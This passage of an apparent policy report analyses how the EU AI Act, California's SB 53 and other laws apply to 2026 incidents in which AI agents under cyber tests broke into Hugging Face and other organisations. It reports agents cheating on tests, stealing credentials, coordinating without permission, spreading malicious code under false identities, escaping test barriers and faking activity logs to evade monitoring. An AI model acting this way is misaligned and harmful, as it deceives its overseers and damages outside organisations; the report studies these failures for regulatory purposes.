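| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems and spread through them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in and told Hugging Face |
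| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one machine. They collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data and placed part of it in public datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 logged events and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI's customers were unaffected, but OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first announcement that the agents had also used other people's accounts on four other services.

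The research model's agents carried out the main attack. One Sol agent repeated an attack that others had developed, ran code on a single server and got little further. Another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows of a dataset used to test models.

Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose. Many of them may never have interacted with Hugging Face, and some explicitly refused to. The full report, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, draws on six days spent at OpenAI's premises.

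OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames the breach on four habits of the agents and one failure by OpenAI. The agents cheated by looking for the test's answers online instead of solving the tasks. They rarely gave up, even though 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. They communicated without permission, a habit OpenAI thinks they picked up from training in teamwork. They also took on each other's goals. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead after another posted "GO". OpenAI's failure was to run these tests without the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It says those monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

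That last claim is open to doubt. A researcher quoted in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, objects that detecting one case in hindsight is different from raising a useful alarm in live operation. OpenAI did get an alarm on 27 June, but its staff let the test continue.

### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that someone had misconfigured the supposedly isolated test environments and left them connected to the internet, so the models did not have to escape. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports three victims.

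On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed the exercise in which agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs. The agent that used false identities to promote malicious code had first researched the volunteer who ran the GitHub project. It also messaged real people to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run the code, and later edited its posts to look harmless. The institute could not establish when, if ever, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. GitHub suspended the agent's account. Mondaq, which compares the three disclosures, notes that none of the institute's agents escaped from anything.

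All three organisations had reduced safeguards or set permissive conditions, but they lost control in different ways. OpenAI's barrier failed, Anthropic's was missing by mistake, and the institute had deliberately left internet access open and relied on its agents not to misuse it. Copying OpenAI's repairs would not prevent a mistake like Anthropic's.

Ten in 122 is about 8%, but this is not the failure rate of any product, because the institute was testing how much its agents could do in a hacking exercise, with the model providers' safeguards against hacking switched off. Few customers use a model like that. After its own breach, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The 1,200 agents on the message board are also a poor basis for a rate, because they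 influenced each other, and Anthropic's figure of three organisations is a count of victims rather than a rate.

These figures do not show that products are safe either, because a million runs would produce about 80 cases even if the rate were a thousand times lower than the institute's.

### The research exclusion

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. A developer can therefore train a flawed model, discover the flaws and delete it without first satisfying the AI Office. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

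The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was meant to be contained. The Act defines real-world testing as temporarily trying out an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that it meets the Act's requirements, as when a hospital tries a diagnostic tool on patients. Nobody intended these agents to operate on Hugging Face's live servers, so a regulator probably cannot rely on the exception for real-world testing here.

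### Placing on the market and internal use

Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. As The Next Web points out, the duties in Article 55 start to apply then.

The Commission takes a broader view of timing. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that takes most of the computing power. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use the same starting point and treat whatever the provider later develops from that run as the same model.

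This makes sense for a model that reaches the market. Someone can steal the model or a test can go wrong before release, so a provider that began managing the risks on launch day would start too late. But release usually triggers the Act's duties, and a rule about how long those duties last does not settle whether they apply to a model that is never released.

The guidelines partly address this problem by treating a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for a process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights. This might include an unreleased model that answers a company's support emails. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies therefore cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The guidelines are not binding, but the Act's preamble supports them, because it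 exempts purely internal use only if it meets neither condition.

### The internal-only model

On a straightforward reading, the Act did not apply to the research model. cep takes this view because OpenAI had not released the model and the test was internal. OpenAI describes the model as a prototype that only a few of its staff used, for research, which fits the exclusion well.

OpenAI first referred to "an even more capable pre-release model" in its announcement of 21 July. An update a week later said that this was an internal prototype "never intended for public release". The correction may be accurate, but it also helps OpenAI, because the Commission can more easily justify duties during development if a model is on its way to the market.

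A regulator could still try to bring the research model within the Act through the rule on internal use. OpenAI trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and such research presumably helps it build products. But the same is true of nearly all research at an AI company, so calling it "essential" to a product would leave very little of the exclusion. The argument that the model's use affected people's rights is somewhat better, because the agents used Hugging Face users' credentials and took a private file from one user's account. However, the rule seems to be about internal processes that deal with people, such as ranking employees, and ExploitGym was not supposed to involve anyone outside OpenAI.

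The model's pre-training could matter more. If it came from the same run as a model that OpenAI has released, the guidelines would treat the two as one model. OpenAI says only that the research model was "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not show whether they shared a pre-training run. OpenAI has disclosed more about a different unreleased model, which gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but had different post-training. The guidelines might count it as a version of Astra, though it had no known part in the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike outsiders, the AI Office can demand the training records to find out how the models are related.

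A Commission official argued more simply in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier made much the same argument in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026).

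This line is sensible policy because it spares developers paperwork for contained tests while holding them responsible for tests that affect outsiders. It is harder to find in the Act, since no article treats affecting a market as equivalent to supplying something to it. The best support is the preamble's mention of incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, since development comes before release. But a preamble can only help to interpret an article, and Article 2(8) is fairly clear.

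Four members of the European Parliament disagree with the Commission. The four, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, said in September that it does not apply to research, development or testing, and they want to close this gap. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models still in testing. He describes the Act as product legislation, which is probably the root of the difficulty, since a law written for products contains little that covers models that their developers never intended to release.

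### GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol is much easier to classify because it was already commercially available. The exclusion covers testing before release, so it no longer applied to tests of Sol. OpenAI also could not rely on the extra time given to older models, because Sol came out after August 2025.

OpenAI might answer that it never released the tested form of Sol, which had reduced safeguards and lacked the usual filters. That would be a good argument about a system, but it is weaker for a model, because removing a filter outside the model leaves the model unchanged. So in July OpenAI very probably had to assess and reduce Sol's systemic risks, including those arising in its own tests. The European Commission lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks, and this incident involved both.

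It is less certain whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Fischer and Presta note that it arguably caused none of the four harms in the definition of a serious incident, and that the Commission's guidance, which counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, is not binding. Still, the agents took credentials and private code and controlled live servers, so this was a serious cybersecurity breach, unlike the wiki incident. The Code's five-day limit for reporting such breaches would have run out on 25 July.

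But Sol's agents did only a little of this. If they had acted alone, the incident would have been rather minor, involving ten rows of one dataset and a few from another. Their involvement matters mainly because any report of what Sol did at Hugging Face would have to explain what the research model had done first.

### Whether the next breach would be reportable

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI's breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The two models' different legal positions are a good reason to agree. If OpenAI had given ExploitGym only to the research model, the agents could still have taken the same credentials and code, and Hugging Face would have had to rebuild much the same servers. But any duty to report would have depended on the model's ancestry, a generous reading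 of internal use or the Commission's theory about effects.

The opposing view is that this breach was not reportable either. On cep's reading, the exclusion covers the model that did nearly all the harm. Someone who accepts that could also argue that Sol's remaining share was too small to be serious, and that the Code cannot create a legal duty that is not in the Act. OpenAI's report to the AI Office would then have been voluntary in substance. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but it splits up a joint operation in which agents running on both models shared stolen credentials on the same message board.

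A defender of the exclusion might also argue that developers discover dangerous behaviour through tests, and will run fewer of them if the law makes testing burdensome. That is a good reason not to require permission for each test, but it doesn't justify exempting a company from reporting that a model it was testing broke into someone else's servers.

The problem is likely to grow. Andrš notes that AI companies already describe their systems as heavily involved in AI research, which is often internal deployment. A company can also keep its most capable model in-house for months, a period when the law on reporting is least certain. Soares reports that Google also disclosed such an accident, saying on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

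### The response of the AI Office

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, according to Fischer and Presta. Members of the European Parliament learned of it "from a corporate blog," Benifei said in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

What Anthropic told the AI Office is less well documented. On 1 September the Commission said only that it was in close contact with both companies. In October the AI Office found both companies' voluntary explanations insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. The Commission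 also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings, although several outlets, including Euronews, called this an investigation. In December it planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies to its requests. The same sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. That theory would apply more easily to Sol than to the research model, because it requires a provider that already has a duty to assess risk.

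Another difficulty is that the breach took place about three weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. OpenAI already had duties for Sol, but a fine for events in July would invite a court challenge. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that poor risk management had continued into August, or that a company had given incomplete answers to its questions.

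The AI Office's strongest power is to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. This has no effect on a model that was never on that market, and OpenAI had already stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can always say they have shut a model down and moved on to another. He wants regulators to specify what precautions they could demand, perhaps including limits on internet access until a provider has fixed its safety problems. Checking that the provider complied would take staff, and in July the AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36.

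Hugging Face has few ways to pursue the matter itself. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of model providers. A separate channel accepts them, but only from companies that have built an AI system on the provider's model. A company does not qualify just because the model broke into its servers.

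## California's SB 53 and other United States rules

The AI Act's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market, so the Act is poorly suited to the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies even to models that only their developer has used. It had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the state's emergency services office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. Most of the law's reporting duty depends on death, injury or enormous damage, and the breach caused none of these.

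### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Under SB 53, a general-purpose model is a frontier model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
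2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime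 such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. "Large" frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, and only the attorney general can sue. Smaller developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

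A report under SB 53 can be very short. The developer has to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it plainly and say whether it involved internal use of a model. Europe's Code of Practice also requires a root cause analysis. A California report on the Hugging Face incident could therefore have contained much less than OpenAI later published voluntarily.

### The breach under the first three limbs

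SB 53's provision on model weights does not cover this incident. The agents took credentials and private code from Hugging Face, but there is no sign that anyone took the weights of OpenAI's models, and nobody was injured. The provision is also strangely narrow. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under this provision until someone was hurt. Under the European Code, the same theft counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days.

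The act's whistleblower provisions contain a broader version of this clause of the definition, which covers property damage as well as injury and applies to any foundation model, not only the largest. The difference may be left over from an earlier draft. It has little effect on reporting, because those provisions use the definition only to decide which employees the law protects.

The breach was too small to meet the catastrophic risk test, because nobody died and nobody has suggested that the damage came near $1 billion. It did involve two of the three kinds of conduct the test covers, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. SB 53 also counts intangible property, which probably includes stolen code.

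OpenAI lost control of its agents for days in the everyday sense, but the act's loss-of-control provision requires death or bodily injury, and the act doesn't define "loss of control". John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told a hearing of two California Assembly committees on 10 August 2026 that the term has technical and legal meanings. He declined to classify the breach until OpenAI had finished its investigation, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

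The missing definition could also matter for chatbots. Bowen Wan, whose parents say that ChatGPT coached her to come off her epilepsy medication, died in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. Unlike the Hugging Face breach, her case involves a death. But a chatbot that gives its user terrible advice is hardly out of control in the sense legislators seem to have intended, and GPT-4o may have fallen below the computing threshold.

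The threshold already excludes at least part of another incident. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the same hearing that one of the models in her company's three break-ins was not a frontier model. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with non-frontier models. She suggested considering whether to lower the threshold.

### Deceiving the developer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at the hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that reported his testimony, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Both remarks are fair for the first three limbs, but the fourth needs closer examination because it does not require anyone to be harmed.

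For the rule to apply, the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Mission Local, citing METR's independent investigation, reports that they left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The messages may have been unauthorised without being deceptive, but the faked logs misled OpenAI, which relied on them.

The deception must also have been used to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The agents escaped through software flaws, and exploiting a flaw is not obviously deceptive. Faking logs fits this requirement much better, since logs are a means of monitoring. An investigator would still need to know which agents faked logs, when, and whether the fake logs hid anything important.

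SB 53's exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply here, even though all this happened during a test. The exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour in question is deceiving the developer. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure hacking skills, not to find out whether its models would falsify records. Mission Local describes the law's reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation, but the statute's exception is narrower.

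The last condition, that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet because the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI could add that Lindsay attributed the breach to an unusual combination of conditions that customers would not encounter. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and using a model internally, so the condition could be met even if the public never had access. Agents that will conceal their activity while breaking into a company to cheat on a test might also do so in a hospital's network.

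There is a reasonable argument that OpenAI should have reported the breach, though a court could easily disagree about that last condition. If the duty applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it connected its agents with the break-in, the deadline was 4 August. Snow testified six days after the deadline, but METR and Redwood Research published their findings only in late August, so he may not have known about the logs. The office has not publicly explained how it read the fourth condition.

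The committees' background paper, California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also leaves out deception. It describes the reporting duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the hearing that loss of control counts only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. She understated what the law covers, since a single injury from loss of control is enough under the third limb. But she was right that the law leaves "gaping holes" in what the state learns about cyberattacks.

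### A duty that needs no injury

SB 53's safety framework requirement may fit the breach better than its reporting duty. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A company that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty of up to $1 million, even if no one has been hurt.

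OpenAI ran the ExploitGym tests without the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and its staff let a test continue after an alarm on 27 June. Whether either decision broke the law depends on what OpenAI had promised in its framework. This rule is awkward because a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. It can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August because of the breach.

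Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state may therefore have received information about OpenAI's unreleased models before July. The public cannot find out whether it did, because these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

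### How the bill shrank

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate developers of frontier AI models. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a frontier model, keep the ability to shut it down completely, and hire an outside auditor. A developer whose first offence caused harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

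SB 1047 also defined a safety incident much more broadly. The definition included a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and he is probably right. The agents did things nobody had asked for and got through OpenAI's barriers, though people could still have disputed how much this increased the risk.

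Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he argued that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and lacked an empirical basis. He then asked a group of academics and policy experts for a report, and SB 53 was meant to carry out its recommendations.

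The new bill started out stronger than the law that California now has. The committee's analysis of 11 September 2025 lists what the latest amendments had changed "to address opposition concerns":

| Before the amendments | After them |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Maximum penalty of $10 million | Maximum penalty of $1 million |
| "Large" developers have revenue above $100 million | Above $500 million |
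| Attorney general can adjust which developers the law covers | Department of Technology only makes recommendations |
| Developers publish risk assessments for internal use | They send confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection includes contractors | Employees only |

The amendments also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to events that result in harm. This was the change that mattered most in July 2026, because OpenAI could hardly have argued that it had nothing to report if the definition of a loss-of-control incident had not required an injury.

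The committee gives no separate reason for that change. Even after the amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted at least 60 days to correct mistakes. These objections support a flexible deadline and smaller fines, but they don't justify letting a developer leave a loss of control unreported because nobody was injured.

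Wiener told his colleagues that the amendments had "streamlined and simplified" the safety disclosures, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic, however, supported the bill, arguing that it would make every large developer do what Anthropic and others already did voluntarily, so that nobody could gain an advantage by cutting back on safety.

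Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office promised "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust while encouraging innovation.

### Wiener and the case for a narrow law

Opponents of SB 1047 had called the risks it addressed science fiction, and eight California members of Congress had urged Newsom to reject it because they considered its concerns hypothetical. After the breach, Wiener told Mission Local, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that co-sponsored SB 53, argued that SB 1047 would have let the state begin mandatory audits and require companies to take measures against loss of control.

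It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach. OpenAI had a barrier around its tests and an alarm that went off, but its staff misjudged the alarm. An auditor might have noticed that the monitors were missing, depending on when the audit took place. It is more likely that the state would have heard about the breach from OpenAI within three days rather than from the news.

The case for a narrow law is that little was known about AI's risks in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in bad rules and those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to help by making companies produce evidence that later laws can build on. A narrow definition also spares a small state office from sorting through thousands of trivial reports. Hacking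 victims can turn to other laws, and Hugging Face announced its own incident five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

That argument supports most of SB 53 but not its definition of an incident. If the purpose is to collect evidence, the state should want reports of near misses, because they show how controls fail before anyone dies. The act's preamble says that timely reports should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". The expert group had also recommended a reporting system that would expand the evidence base as much as possible. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

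Newsom's spokesperson answered the critics by saying that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change, which is only partly true. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The definition of a critical safety incident is not included, so this process would not fix the problem that the breach exposed.

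Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate AI training instead.

### What California did next

OpenAI became the first big AI company to ask for changes to SB 53. In a post of 21 August 2026, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security controls.

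This was quite a change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and, according to Constantin, "once fought" SB 53. Its proposal would be an improvement because it requires no injury, and the word "could" would bring in near misses. It would clearly cover the Hugging Face incident, and probably the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, where the agent read non-public files. It would not cover the German wiki, which anyone could edit and which held nothing confidential, or a coding agent that deletes its own customer's database. The post also mentions monitoring for such incidents, but a duty to monitor is of limited use to the state unless the developer must also report what it finds.

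On 9 September Newsom signed two bills on independent checks of AI systems. SB 813 sets up a framework for outside organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither bill requires frontier developers to hire auditors.

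That idea came up nine days later in California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order told a state agency to consult national experts and report by 16 November on whether four changes to the law would be feasible and effective:

- Large frontier developers would have independent verifiers based in their laboratories.
- Verifiers would check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file.
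- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", which a verifier would keep testing.
- The definition of a critical safety incident would include a range of loss-of-control incidents, among them those recently reported.

The last item is close to an official admission that SB 53 did not cover them. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) names the Hugging Face attack as the kind of incident the new definition should include. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revives parts of the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

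On-site verifiers would probably achieve more than a kill switch. OpenAI was able to stop its tests in July once it understood what was happening, but it had no one who recognised the danger in time. On-site verifiers could also ask questions that outsiders have not been able to pursue. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated the incident, and a verifier with legal powers would not have to accept such terms.

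None of this will happen quickly. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving verifiers, and only the legislature can change SB 53's definitions. Newsom leaves office in January, but at the end of September he did not rule out calling legislators back for a special session, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating the breach and has subpoenaed OpenAI over several incidents. He could examine whether OpenAI violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework or by making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Neither would require him to prove that any of the incidents was a critical safety incident. A penalty of $1 million per violation would mean little to a company of OpenAI's size, and the documents he obtains may be more useful than any fine.

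### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began with nearly the same incident definition as SB 1047. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" counted as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, when it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This definition comes closer than any other American wording to covering unintended behaviour as such, and the Hugging Face breach would have had a good chance of meeting it.

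New York does not seem to have kept that limb. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to align it with SB 53, and the amended definition appears to follow California's four limbs. The penalties also fell, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original text allowed up to $10 million and $30 million, according to the Assembly committee's comparison of the two bills. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, so when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to report faster there than in California, but about much the same rare events.

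New York understandably gave way to California's definition. Companies dislike following two definitions of the same thing, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom had promoted the law as a blueprint for other states. But New York also copied a gap in SB 53 that California had not yet discovered.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first American law to require third-party safety auditors. Ziosi and colleagues count SB 315 among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired. The audit requirement is its most useful addition, because an auditor can find a badly isolated test environment before an agent escapes from it, even if the law defines an incident narrowly.

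Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the three state laws, do not think the laws are enough. On 4 September they called on AI companies to negotiate a common limit on the pace of development, with independent verification. They acknowledged that the technology would probably move faster than governments could.

### Washington

No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. NIST and its partner agencies have published a definition of a control incident that would fit the Hugging Face breach well, but following their practices is voluntary. Under SB 53, however, the Office of Emergency Services can designate federal rules or guidance with reporting standards at least as strict as California's, and a developer can then choose to follow those instead. A developer that does so violates California law if it fails to meet the federal standard.

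The White House has preferred an agreement with the industry. On 29 September 2026, President Trump announced a voluntary accord under which technology companies would "self-police" AI development, as CBS News put it. Under the first deadlines, reported by Reuters on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

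If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors before California publishes its criteria for approving them. Auditors who start work a month before the minimum standards are due will have to decide for themselves what to check. The accord also includes Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. The deadlines are promises, so a company that misses one does not break the law.

The Federal Trade Commission, which is conducting its own inquiry, could make such promises harder to break. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies. A company that advertises safety controls it does not have may be deceiving its customers. The ban on unfair practices is harder to use, because the commission must show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid. Harm to Hugging Face's users might meet that test, but harm to visitors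 to a little-used German wiki almost certainly would not.

A bill in Congress would go much further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. It defines loss of control by the system's behaviour, such as acting against its operators' instructions or subverting a shutdown mechanism, whether or not anyone is injured. But developers would have to test a system only before deploying it, and the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be deployed.

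The federal government has put more effort into stopping state regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing while telling the states to do nothing too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

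An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Only an act of Congress or a court ruling could do that, and SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict. The companies reasonably object to having to follow 50 different laws, but their objection is weaker because the three states that have legislated on frontier models passed similar laws, and there is no federal reporting duty to replace theirs.

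## China, South Korea, Japan, India and the United Kingdom

Of these five countries, only South Korea has a general AI statute that, like the European Union's, sets companies' duties according to risk. Japan also has an AI statute, but it places almost no enforceable duties on companies. China has a series of separate regulations, India regulates AI through its rules for online platforms, and the United Kingdom relies mostly on laws that predate modern AI.

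The table shows how each country's rules on AI or synthetic media treat four behaviours from the earlier cases. It leaves out general laws on discrimination, hacking and personal data, which cover some of what those rules don't.

| Country | Sexual deepfake | Biased hiring decision | Agent deletes data | Agent enters another organisation's systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Labels; removal and reporting of illegal content | General duty on generative AI providers to prevent discrimination | No | No |
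| South Korea | Labels | Duties for high-impact systems, mostly without fines so far | Possibly, for the largest models, under a rule drafted in 2026 | Possibly, under the same draft |
| Japan | No | No | No | No |
| India | Labels, preventive measures, removal within hours | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Criminal offence; duties on platforms | No | No | No |

### China

China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued them with three other agencies. Companies that generate synthetic images, sound or video must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and, if the material might mislead the public, add a label that people can see or hear. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell viewers when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the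 company must first make that user responsible for labelling it, and must then keep a record for at least six months.

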